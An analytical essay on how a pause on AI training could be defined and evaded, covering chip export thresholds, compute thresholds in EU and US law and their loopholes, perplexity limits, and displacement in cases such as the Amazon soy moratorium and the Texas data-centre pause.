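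But the H20 had more memory than the original H100 and could read it about 20% faster. When a company runs a finished model for its users, the chips often spend more time reading memory than doing arithmetic. So the H20 was good at running large models, even though it was poorly suited to training them. In April 2025 the United States began to require a licence for the H20 and other chips with comparable memory or data-exchange speeds. A few months later it agreed to grant licences.

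A January 2026 rule loosened the controls considerably. It allows officials to approve exports to China case by case if a chip scores below 21,000 and reads memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which scores about 15,800, is below both limits. The rule also caps what a company can ship to China at half of what it ships to American customers. This cap addresses a weakness of per-chip limits, which don't stop anyone from buying more chips.

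### Will people game any threshold?

Someone will adjust to almost any threshold, but adjusting to it doesn't necessarily defeat it. If a navy builds a cruiser because a limit stops it from building a battleship, the limit has still prevented the battleship.

A limit's effectiveness depends on how much of the forbidden result people can get without passing it. The A800 gave buyers most of what the A100 did. A missile with three warheads was more dangerous than the single-warhead missile it replaced, so both sides could make up for the launcher limit by adding warheads. The 8-inch cruiser was much worse than the ships the rules blocked, and the H20 was much worse for training than the chips they blocked.

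Choosing the right quantity to limit therefore tends to matter more than setting the limit low. If the United States had kept its 2022 measure but halved the limit on data exchange to 300 gigabytes per second, a chip just below that limit would have needed about 120 days for a job that took an A100 100 days. Limiting arithmetic speed directly had a far larger effect, because training a model is mostly arithmetic.

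How a rule combines its limits also affects how easy it is to avoid. Under the Washington treaty, a ship counted as a capital ship if it exceeded either the tonnage limit or the gun limit, so a cruiser had to stay below both. The 2022 chip rule applied only to chips that exceeded both of its limits, so Nvidia could stay below whichever one was easier.

A drafter could respond by limiting everything that might matter, so that exceeding any one limit triggers the rule. In the warehouse example, a height limit would stop builders from making up for lost floor area by building taller. But it would also stop a small, tall grain store that brought hardly any lorries. Each added limit closes a way around the rule but restricts some harmless activity.

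The alternative is to start with one or two limits and change them when people find a way around them. This works only if the authorities can act quickly. Nvidia introduced the A800 about a month after the first chip rule, and the government took a year to replace the rule. In a 12-month pause, that correction would have arrived just as the pause ended.

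## Compute thresholds in AI law

AI laws also use thresholds, imposing duties on a developer when the number of operations used to train a model exceeds a set amount. The developer then has to test the model or write reports but can carry on training, so none of these laws is a pause. But a government drafting a pause would probably borrow its definitions from them, since developers already keep the records these laws require. The pause would then have the same gaps, and developers would have far more reason to use them.

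### What each law counts

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Other tests | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 10^23 | Produces language, or images or video from text | Documentation and a copyright policy |
| EU, models with systemic risk | 10^25 | The developer can contest it | Risk assessment, incident reports, security |
| EU, modified models | One third of the original model's compute | None | The modifier takes on a developer's duties |
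| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10^26 | Main duties apply if revenue exceeds $500 million | Similar to California's |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | None | Reports to the federal government |

The 10^23 FLOP threshold comes from the European Commission's guidelines, not the AI Act itself. Developers use roughly this much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission treats the threshold only as an indication that a model is general-purpose. A chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP is not a general-purpose model, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP could be one.

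The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer can contest this by showing that its model is less capable than those models, but not by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

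The EU total is cumulative and includes the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The total excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning.

Developers can use any estimation method that they judge accurate to within 30%. A developer that honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP is below the threshold, even though the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25. This hardly matters when the consequence of crossing the threshold is a risk assessment, but in a pause it would give every developer a reason to pick the method that gives the lowest estimate.

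California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report when it releases the model and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but has almost no revenue is exempt from these additional duties.

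New York's legislature passed its own version, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, with a test based on compute spending. Amendments in 2026 replaced that test with one based on revenue and brought the definitions close to California's. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. This federal threshold may never have covered a finished model. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) knew of no model above 10^26 operations and about 20 above 10^25 at the end of December 2024.

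### Four ways to need less training compute

Pistillo and Villalobos describe four techniques that let a developer reach a given capability with less training compute. They checked each against the executive order, the AI Act and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The Commission's guidelines and SB 53 came later and have closed some of the gaps.

| Technique | Executive order | EU now | California now |
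|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Unclear | Counted | Counted |
| Learning from an existing model | Not addressed | Compute used to train the older model left out | No specific rule |
| Expanding an existing model | Unclear | All stages counted | Probably all stages counted |
| More compute at inference | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

Fine-tuning is the simplest way around a compute threshold. A developer could train a model to just under the threshold, stop, then do a large amount of further general-purpose training and call it fine-tuning. SB 1047 would have counted fine-tuning only if the model was already above 10^26 before the fine-tuning began. SB 53 counts the original run together with any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting one run in two.

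Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, whether in one instalment or several. The cutoff was meant to spare regulators from counting every small adjustment. Hugging Face, where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama alone. They based the cutoff on the smallest addition that reliably makes a model better. In the data they used, a model's test error varied by about 1% by chance, so an improvement had to reach about 2% to be convincing. Error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, so reducing it by 2% takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the compute, an increase of 14.4%.

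That figure assumes that fine-tuning works like more pretraining, but it can work much better. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a method that greatly improved a language model's performance on some tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute. A 15% cut-off is a reasonable way to spare small firms some paperwork, but it would leave a large loophole in a pause.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is harder to deal with. Suppose a developer trains a "teacher" model with 500 billion parameters, using 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and never releases it. The developer then trains a "student" with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The teacher writes a trillion of those tokens, which takes another 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission counts the compute for writing private training data but expressly excludes the compute for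 training the teacher, so the student's EU total is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the 10^25 threshold.

The teacher may also fall outside the AI Act, which does not cover models used only for research and development before release. But this exclusion might not apply, because under the guidelines a model counts as on the market if the developer uses it in internal processes that are essential for a product, and making the student might be such a process.

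California handles the hidden teacher better, because SB 53 applies to training as well as release. A developer that trained the teacher above 10^26 is covered even if nobody outside ever uses it. But a second company that distils a student from someone else's model has trained nothing above the threshold. New York's June 2025 bill addressed this by including any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. California's definition, which New York largely adopted in the amendments, has no such clause.

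Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and related techniques can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. That is a generous reading of the evidence, because several of their examples show only that a student model was seven to ten times smaller than its teacher, not that it performed as well. In the one direct comparison they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. Their estimates for reinforcement learning are better supported. An agent that learned from already trained agents matched one trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps, and then surpassed it.

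One proposal for models distilled from another model is to cover every student whose teacher was above the threshold. Another is to lower the threshold tenfold for students. The first is better because it doesn't depend on knowing how much compute distillation saves, though it does require developers to record which models each student learned from.

Model expansion means adding new, untrained parameters to a trained model and training the larger model. Studies that Pistillo and Villalobos cite report compute savings of 20% to 76%. If a developer trains a small model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, expands it and trains it with another 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the EU counts 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, because its total includes the compute used to train any weights the developer reuses. But if expansion halves the compute needed, a developer can build the equivalent of a 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP model with 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and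 no current law counts the compute saved. There seems to be little reason for a law to count this saving and ignore those from every other improvement in training methods.

The largest gap in compute thresholds is inference. A developer can have a model try a problem many times and keep the best answer, or reason at length before it replies. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per request can make up for training with about 100 times less compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 FLOP per request. At 10^14 per request, it might perform like a model trained with 10^26.

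This method uses so much compute per request that it suits a few valuable tasks better than a free chatbot. At 10^14 FLOP per request, ten billion requests would use as much compute as training the model did. The compute required limits the method's commercial use more than its danger, since an attacker looking for a flaw in a hospital's software might need only a few thousand requests.

Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the extra inference into training compute and add it to the total. But developers and customers can change the amount of inference after release, so a model could cross the threshold because a customer had it reason for longer, then drop below it the next day. Inference needs either its own limit or a test of what the model can do when users run it with a lot of inference compute.

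### Three modifiers, each below one third

The EU's one-third rule has a gap that Pistillo and Villalobos do not discuss, because the Commission published the rule later. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes its weights. Three unconnected companies then modify it in turn, and each adds 30% of the original compute.

| | Compute added | Share of the original | Share of the model received | Running total |
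|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | – | – | – | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| Company A | 1.8 × 10^24 | 30% | 30% | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Company B | 1.8 × 10^24 | 30% | 23% | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| Company C | 1.8 × 10^24 | 30% | 19% | 1.14 × 10^25 |

Together the companies have added 90%, but none has passed one third on its own. This is true whether "the original model" means the first model or the one each company received, because the second reading can only make the shares smaller.

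The guidelines have no rule for adding up the compute used by successive modifiers, so this gap remains. The European Commission still has some room to act, because the one-third threshold is only an indication. The underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the Commission could decide that Company C's work did so at 30%. If the companies were working on behalf of the original developer, their work would all count as part of that developer's own model.

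The finished model is also above 10^25 FLOP, since the compute used to produce reused weights counts towards the total. It therefore meets the test for systemic risk. But no company has passed the limit that would make it responsible, and the original developer's model was below the threshold when the developer handed it over. The guidelines leave it unclear who would have to carry out the risk assessment.

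The obvious fix is to keep a running total of the compute added to a model and pass it on with the model. Company B would then be responsible, because its work brings the total to 60%. But a small firm that added 1% to a model already at 33% would also become responsible for everything. A minimum contribution, such as 5%, would exempt that firm. Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% rule would cover all three companies without a running total, but six companies adding 14% each would escape it unless someone totaled their additions.

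A Commission spokesperson explained the high limit to the technology news site The Stack by saying that many European businesses only modify existing models, and that small changes should not bring them all the obligations of a developer. A pause would have to be stricter. If it exempted modifications that used less than one third of the original model's compute, three companies could together nearly double the compute in a model without any of them breaking the rule.

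A company that modifies a very large model has more freedom if the developer publishes how much compute the original took. If the modifier doesn't know this figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines replace the limit with one third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. If the original took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the modifier's limit falls from 10^26 FLOP to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1% of the original compute.

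Under California's SB 53, a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. The law has no one-third rule, so it doesn't cover a chain of companies that each modify a model using fewer than 10^26 operations.

### How a fixed threshold ages

Even if a law counted every operation correctly, its threshold would let through more capable models each year, because developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given capability with less compute. If efficiency improves r-fold a year, the compute needed after t years is

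C(t) = C(0) ÷ r^t

and it falls tenfold after ln 10 ÷ ln r years. At r = 3 that takes 2.1 years, and at r = 6 it takes 1.3.

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI and elsewhere. They compared language models released from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in predicting text halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95% range of 5 to 14 months means a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year, so a tenfold fall could take 1.4 to 3.9 years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models by their test scores, estimates a somewhat faster fall.

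A single rate may be the wrong way to describe algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the estimated progress depended on scale. Some new methods save a lot of compute in large models but very little in small ones. The savings near 10^25 FLOP could therefore be much larger than those near 10^22, and experiments on small models will tend to understate them.

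Negotiators agreed on the EU's threshold in December 2023. If the compute needed to train an equivalent model falls threefold each year (r = 3), a model that needed 10^25 FLOP then would need about 3.7 × 10^23 by December 2026. At r = 6 it would need 4.6 × 10^22, which is below even the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model. These figures are extrapolations, and a constant rate can't be expected to hold over so wide a range of sizes. But even r = 2 would reduce the requirement eightfold in three years.

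Developers use more compute every year, so more models cross a fixed threshold. Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. The AI Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced current models, which is a reason to raise the threshold as the frontier advances. A pause meant to keep a dangerous capability out of reach would have to lower its threshold.

A one-year pause that left the threshold unchanged would stop only part of the growth in capability. Growth in "adjusted compute", the compute a model would have needed under older methods, gives a rough measure of the effect. Pistillo and Villalobos use the term only for savings from recycling earlier models, but here it covers all gains in efficiency. With Heim and Koessler's fourfold annual growth in training compute and a threefold annual gain in efficiency (r = 3), adjusted compute would grow twelvefold without a pause.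 If a pause stopped all growth in actual compute but did not affect efficiency, adjusted compute would still triple. On a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that grow by multiplication, that is 44% of the growth without a pause (ln 3 ÷ ln 12). At r = 6 it would be 56%. The true share would probably be lower, because researchers need large training runs to find out which new methods work, and the pause would forbid some of those runs.

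The authorities can update a threshold, but not always quickly. The European Commission can change the EU's figures by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. In California, a state department has to recommend changes every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

Training compute can be a rough guide to a model's capability. In September 2025, Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released that August, than GPT-4.5, released that February, even though GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI had not published either figure, so Epoch inferred this from indirect evidence. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI could make progress faster by doing more post-training on a smaller model than by pretraining another very large one. It expected the next generation to use more compute again.

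### Has any developer stayed below a threshold on purpose?

The evidence so far shows only that developers could exploit this gap. Pistillo and Villalobos explain how a developer could use the four techniques to avoid a legal threshold, but they name no developer that has done so. Epoch gives a commercial explanation for GPT-5's lower compute, so GPT-5 isn't an example either.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence about how often developers use these techniques to avoid a law. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and the techniques all have good commercial uses. Companies distil models, for example, because smaller ones are cheaper to run. To show that a company did so to avoid a law, an investigator would need internal records, such as a plan for a larger run that the company cut back after its lawyers read it. There are also too few large models to test whether they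 bunch just below a threshold.

Companies would gain little from avoidance, which is the stronger reason to doubt that it is common. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of training at 10^26 FLOP at around $100 million. A company that can afford this saves little by avoiding a safety report, and it may have other models that require one anyway. Under a pause, the same threshold would determine whether the company could train its next model at all, so the apparent rarity of avoidance so far is a poor guide to how developers would behave.

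### Setting limits by perplexity

One alternative is to limit a measure of how good the model is, regardless of the resources used to build it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026.

Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores are better, and a perfect prediction would score 0. Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity. OpenAI measures its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it kept out of their training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

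The last column below converts each score back into a probability, e^(−score), assuming natural logarithms. It is a geometric average over all tokens.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began to solve open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
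| Range in which Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree not to go past a set score until they can understand and monitor AI systems better. The agreement would define "better" by a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. This amounts to a pause that ends when the milestone is met. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he did not propose a first limit or a date.

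Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit doesn't weaken as training becomes more efficient. If researchers find a way to train the same model with a third of the compute, its perplexity stays the same, so the limit applies to it as before. This matters to Pachocki because he thinks AI systems could produce rapid improvements in pretraining as early as 2027. Developers also couldn't avoid the limit by distilling or expanding a model if the resulting model scored better than the limit allowed.

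But the measure doesn't count whatever happens after pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter, thezvi, that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period came from post-training and from models that reason at length. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stay close to GPT-4's score, they could have built something like GPT-5.2 without breaking the agreement.

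Pachocki concedes this point, and three others:

- Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. The case for it is that new abilities have appeared as scores fell, though nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score.
- Some of any text is unpredictable, so there is a lowest possible score, and nobody knows what it is.

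The lowest possible score is unknown, so it is hard to judge how large the difference between two scores is. If the minimum is 0.60, a model that improves from 0.76 to 0.70 has removed 38% of the error it could still remove. If the minimum is 0.30, it has removed 13%. A limit that looks only slightly above today's models could therefore allow a very large improvement.

Scores are hard to compare partly because developers cut text into tokens in different ways. Suppose two equally good models read the same 100 bytes of text, and each has a total error of 25. A model that cuts the text into 25 tokens scores 1.0 per token, while one that cuts it into 20 scores 1.25 and looks worse. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, suggested measuring the error per byte, which would give both models the same score. Microsoft could compare MAI-2 Base directly with OpenAI's models only because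 they use the same tokens and OpenAI gave Microsoft access to the test data.

The same problem may affect OpenAI's own chart. Zvi Mowshowitz reports a concern that the scores were not corrected for a change in OpenAI's tokens after GPT-4. If the new tokens were longer, later models would look worse than they were, and some of the similarity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 would be an artifact of the change. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

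A limit would also give developers, who normally try to score well on the test, a reason to prefer a mediocre score. If the test consisted of computer code, a developer could keep its score down by training the model on less code while still improving it at everything else. So an outside body would need to choose test data that covers many kinds of text and keep it secret.

A perplexity limit would work best alongside a compute threshold. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, then measure perplexity during the run and stop if it approaches the limit. A compute threshold can also include the compute used in post-training, but it doesn't measure how much post-training improves the model, and neither limit covers inference. A pause would therefore still need separate tests of what the finished system can do.

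### A first filter, or rules for companies

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms. Heim and Koessler recommend training compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, not as a measure of risk. They say regulators should then rely on capability tests. Compute suits this purpose because developers can estimate it before training, regulators can check it from outside, and small developers can see at once that a rule does not apply to them.

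Using a compute threshold as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that it catches harmless models, because a closer review will clear them. It does less to address the concern that dangerous models fall below the threshold, since nobody reviews those models closely. The EU partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate models below 10^25 FLOP. SB 53 gives California's regulators no similar power.

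A pause could use the filter in the same way. Developers would need permission for any run above a low threshold, and a reviewer would decide which runs to stop. A low threshold would miss fewer dangerous runs but would bring more applications. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, and fewer than 40 had trained one above 10^24. Lowering the threshold tenfold would therefore have roughly doubled the number of organisations to supervise, which is manageable. The number has probably grown since.

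Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They would regulate the large companies that develop the most advanced AI, and identify them by something like annual spending on AI research and development. The rules would then cover how each company manages risk across all its work. A company could not avoid them by moving compute from pretraining to fine-tuning or inference, or by keeping a teacher model in-house. Spending is also a better test than revenue, because it would catch a start-up that has billions from investors but no customers.

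Company-based rules also leave gaps. A firm could split into smaller ones, as some French employers appear to have done, though a law can prevent much of this by counting affiliates together, as SB 53 does for revenue. The rules would still not cover a small independent company that distils a powerful model from another company's. That risk was modest in 2025, because the most capable models came from companies with enormous budgets, but it grows as efficiency improves.

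A more basic difficulty for a pause is that a rule about companies settles who has to stop, but not what they have to stop doing. A large developer trains thousands of models, most of them small experiments, and a pause on all of them would also halt the safety research that the pause was meant to make time for. The drafters would still have to define the forbidden training runs by compute, perplexity or tested capability. They could borrow Ball and Ramakrishnan's company-wide coverage, so that a company above the spending limit would have to declare all its large training and inference work, whether or not each project crossed the threshold.

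## Activity that moves to other places, firms or times

Even a precisely defined pause with no exceptions covers only certain places, people and times. Displacement is restricted activity that moves outside those limits because of the pause.

Suppose a county pauses quarrying for a year. Builders who need gravel can buy it in the next county, or from a quarry on federal land that the county cannot close. They can also wait and buy twice as much the following year. None of this breaks the rule, so inspectors would report full compliance.

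Measuring displacement means comparing a neighbour's output during a pause with what it would have been without the pause, which nobody can observe. For example, say one county pauses quarrying, and the next county's output rises from 100,000 tonnes in the year before the pause to 130,000 during it. If output would otherwise have stayed at 100,000, then 30,000 tonnes moved. If a building boom would have raised it to 120,000 anyway, only 10,000 did. The leakage rate, assuming the paused county would have dug 50,000 tonnes, is 60% in the first case and 20% in the second.

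### The Amazon soy moratorium

In 2006 Greenpeace linked three American grain traders to the clearing of millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest. That July, two associations whose members handled 90% of the soy grown there promised not to buy soy from newly cleared land for two years. They kept renewing the promise and made it indefinite in 2016. Farmers had made no promise to stop clearing land, and AP's *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (2026) explains that Brazilian law still let them clear a fifth of their land in the Amazon. However, they could no longer count on selling soy grown on newly cleared land.

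The participants later moved the cut-off date from 24 July 2006 to 22 July 2008 to match a revision of Brazil's forest law. The change pardoned anyone who had cleared forest between those dates and gave other farmers some reason to hope for another pardon.

Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, estimated how much forest the moratorium saved. On land suitable for soy in the Amazon, the share of forest lost each year fell from 3.2% before the moratorium to 1.1% in 2006–2016. But it also fell, from 2.7% to about 1.3%, in the nearest part of the Cerrado, a savanna the moratorium did not cover. The government had tightened enforcement in both regions, and crop prices had dropped.

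The study isolated the moratorium's effect by comparing land suitable for soy with unsuitable land in both the Amazon and the Cerrado. Yearly forest loss fell by 0.98 percentage points more on suitable land in the Amazon and by 0.42 points more in the Cerrado, a difference of 0.56 points. The full statistical model, which also adjusts for local conditions, gives an effect of 0.66 ± 0.32 points. That amounts to 18,000 ± 9,000 square kilometres of forest over ten years, or about 35% of what farmers would otherwise have cleared.

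Leakage into the Cerrado would inflate this estimate. Suppose the moratorium prevented 100 square kilometres of clearing in the Amazon but pushed 20 into an equally large part of the Cerrado. Comparing the two regions would give a saving of 120 square kilometres, when the net saving is 80.

Heilmayr and colleagues therefore looked for signs of such a shift. Forest loss on land suitable for soy in the Cerrado did not rise near the Amazon border relative to similar land farther away, as it might have if farmers had moved just across the border. This is weak evidence, because soy could have moved to near and distant parts of the Cerrado alike. A better test compares land in the Cerrado that is suitable for soy with land that is not. Forest loss fell at least as much on the suitable land, which makes a large shift unlikely. Other policies that reduced clearing could still have masked a smaller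 shift.

A growing share of the forest cleared for soy is in distant parts of the Cerrado, and company promises cover less than half of the Cerrado's soy exports. UCSB Bren School's *Decade-long Amazon soy moratorium Brazil reduced deforestation* calls the evidence of a shift slight but the risk a continuing concern.

Inside the Amazon, soy moved mostly onto old pasture. Before the moratorium, 30% of new soy fields replaced forest, and afterwards only about 1% did, according to Mongabay's *Brazil's soy moratorium dramatically reduced Amazon deforestation* (2015). The traders wanted to stop clearing, not soy farming, so this shift would become leakage if ranchers who sold their pasture then cleared forest for their cattle. Heilmayr and colleagues repeated their analysis on land that had not become soy fields by 2017 and found no significant rise in clearing. They also found no rise on the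 unplanted parts of soy farms, or in areas that nobody monitored for the moratorium. Their method can't detect effects through world prices, so they make no claim about deforestation worldwide.

Farmers could also have sold to the traders who had not joined, but those traders probably bought too little. The Amazon's soy harvest grew from 4.9 million tonnes in 2006 to 17.2 million in 2019. If 30% of that growth had still come from newly cleared forest, it would have amounted to about 3.7 million tonnes, or 21% of the 2019 harvest. With their original 10% share of the trade, the traders who had not joined could have bought only about half of that.

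The moratorium worked only where traders could check whether farmers had cleared forest. They used satellites to detect clearing and a public register to identify the landowner. Heilmayr and colleagues found no significant effect in places with neither moratorium monitoring nor registered properties. Where both were present, yearly forest loss fell by about 1.5 percentage points.

The moratorium has now largely collapsed, though not because soy moved elsewhere. In August 2025 Brazil's competition authority ordered the group that ran the moratorium to stop its audits, on the grounds that competing firms were jointly setting purchasing conditions. The Supreme Court suspended the order, according to Swissinfo's *Sustainable soy*. The states of Mato Grosso and Rondônia had meanwhile passed laws denying tax benefits to participating traders. The laws came back into force in early 2026, and the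 main traders left because of them (*STF retoma julgamento de leis estaduais que punem signatárias da moratória* (2026)). In August 2026 the Supreme Court upheld both the state laws and traders' right to make such a pact.

AP cites a study in *Science* that estimates that ending the moratorium could cause up to 14,000 square kilometres of extra clearing over the next decade. That is most of the area the moratorium saved in its first decade. Much of that clearing would be postponed rather than leaked, because farmers might have cleared the same forest years ago without the moratorium.

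### Texas data centres

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott stopped new data centres from connecting to Texas's main power grid until the state had audited their use of power and water. Large users, mostly data centres, had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the most the grid had ever supplied at once (Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026)).

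National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) pointed out two likely gaps in the governor's order: the about 50 counties outside the area run by the grid operator, ERCOT, and data centres that generate all their own power. Jacobs, in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects to scrutinize power*, reported that the order covered neither.

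Chevron's plan to supply Microsoft with 2.67 gigawatts from a gas-fired plant near the town of Pecos looks like displacement, but it predates the pause. Chevron announced the plant in 2025 and signed the contract in June 2026 (Cleanview's *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*). The plant needs no grid connection, so it could move ahead during the pause, according to Kern (2026), in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*.

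Other figures for self-powered sites also include projects that began before the grid pause. By mid-November, Cleanview had counted permits for 24 gigawatts of on-site gas plants for Texas data centres, of which only about 3 gigawatts were running or under construction. About 21 of the 24 gigawatts were permitted before 21 September, when Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres. Air permits take more than two months to issue, so the developers must have applied before the grid pause. Many had good reasons to generate their own power anyway. Chevron's head of new energies said that officials in Austin had told data centres to bring their own power.

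The September halt also closed most of the gap for self-powered sites after only seven weeks. The gap reopened in mid-November, when the state resumed issuing permits but left the grid pause in place. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign that the grid pause had ended by 28 November. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December (KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026)).

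The published figures show how much activity the rule left out, but not how much moved because of it. They also don't count developers who gave up on Texas and built in another state. Measuring either would require knowing what each developer had planned in July. The queue is a poor guide to that, because some companies asked for connections at several sites and intended to build at only one. A company that had applied in Dallas and Houston and then built in El Paso might have been planning to drop one of the first two anyway.

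The leakage rate depends heavily on which requests are in the denominator. In September, ERCOT placed only 66.4 gigawatts of the requests in its top tier. If 5 gigawatts had switched to on-site power because of the pause, the leakage rate would be about 1% measured against the whole queue but 7.5% measured against that tier.

Whether such a switch counts as leakage depends on the purpose of the pause. A self-powered data centre puts no strain on the grid, but it can use as much water as any other, and its gas turbines make noise and pollute the air. Abbott's order gave both the grid and local water supplies as reasons.

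A new pause in Texas is expected mainly to delay projects. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January 2027, has promised one until the legislature passes stricter rules. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts that a pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 gigawatts, or 2.5% of the capacity it expects the country to add in 2027–2030. If agencies then took six to eight months to approve projects, instead of two, the delayed capacity would rise to about 7 gigawatts. Rystad assumes that developers will still build the delayed projects, and expects most to be running by the end of 2030.

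*Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk* (Walton, 2026) reported in August that another research firm, BloombergNEF, had estimated that 20% of the country's planned capacity was at risk of delay. The two figures are compatible because a project can be at risk without ending up late.

Developers can also do work earlier than planned. Rystad notes that some have reason to apply early for land-clearing permits. Cleanview expects the state to approve another 6 to 10 gigawatts of on-site power plants before Hinojosa takes office.

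### Does an AI pause hand the lead to rivals?

A pause moves AI development to another firm only if that firm trains more because the paused firm trains less. If Anthropic paused, for instance, Google might train more by renting chips that Anthropic would have used. A common objection to pausing is that somebody else will carry on and take the lead, but this can happen without leakage. Anthropic would fall behind even if Google trained exactly the models it would have trained anyway.

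Written out in full, the objection runs:

1. Rivals that the pause does not bind will keep developing AI.
2. They can keep up their pace without new work from the developers that stopped.
3. The pause will last longer than the lead of the developers that stopped.
4. Those developers will not be able to regain the lead afterwards.
5. Losing the lead would do more harm than the pause prevents.

Rivals will probably continue developing AI unless an agreement binds them too. Their pace and the size of the American lead are harder to judge. In December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk analyzed what would happen to both if American developers slowed down. It estimates that Chinese developers are about 6–7 months behind and would be 13–14 months behind if they could not follow American work.

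The smaller figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, which compares the release dates of Chinese and American models. The larger one rests on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The institute calculates that the leading American developers' roughly 16-fold advantage in computing power should alone put them 13 months ahead. It then estimates that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months by distilling American models.

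The growth rates used earlier for compute thresholds allow a rough check. If compute grows fourfold and training methods improve threefold each year, a 16-fold advantage equals ln 16 ÷ ln 12 = 1.12 years of progress, or about 13 months. If methods improve sixfold a year, it equals 10 or 11 months.

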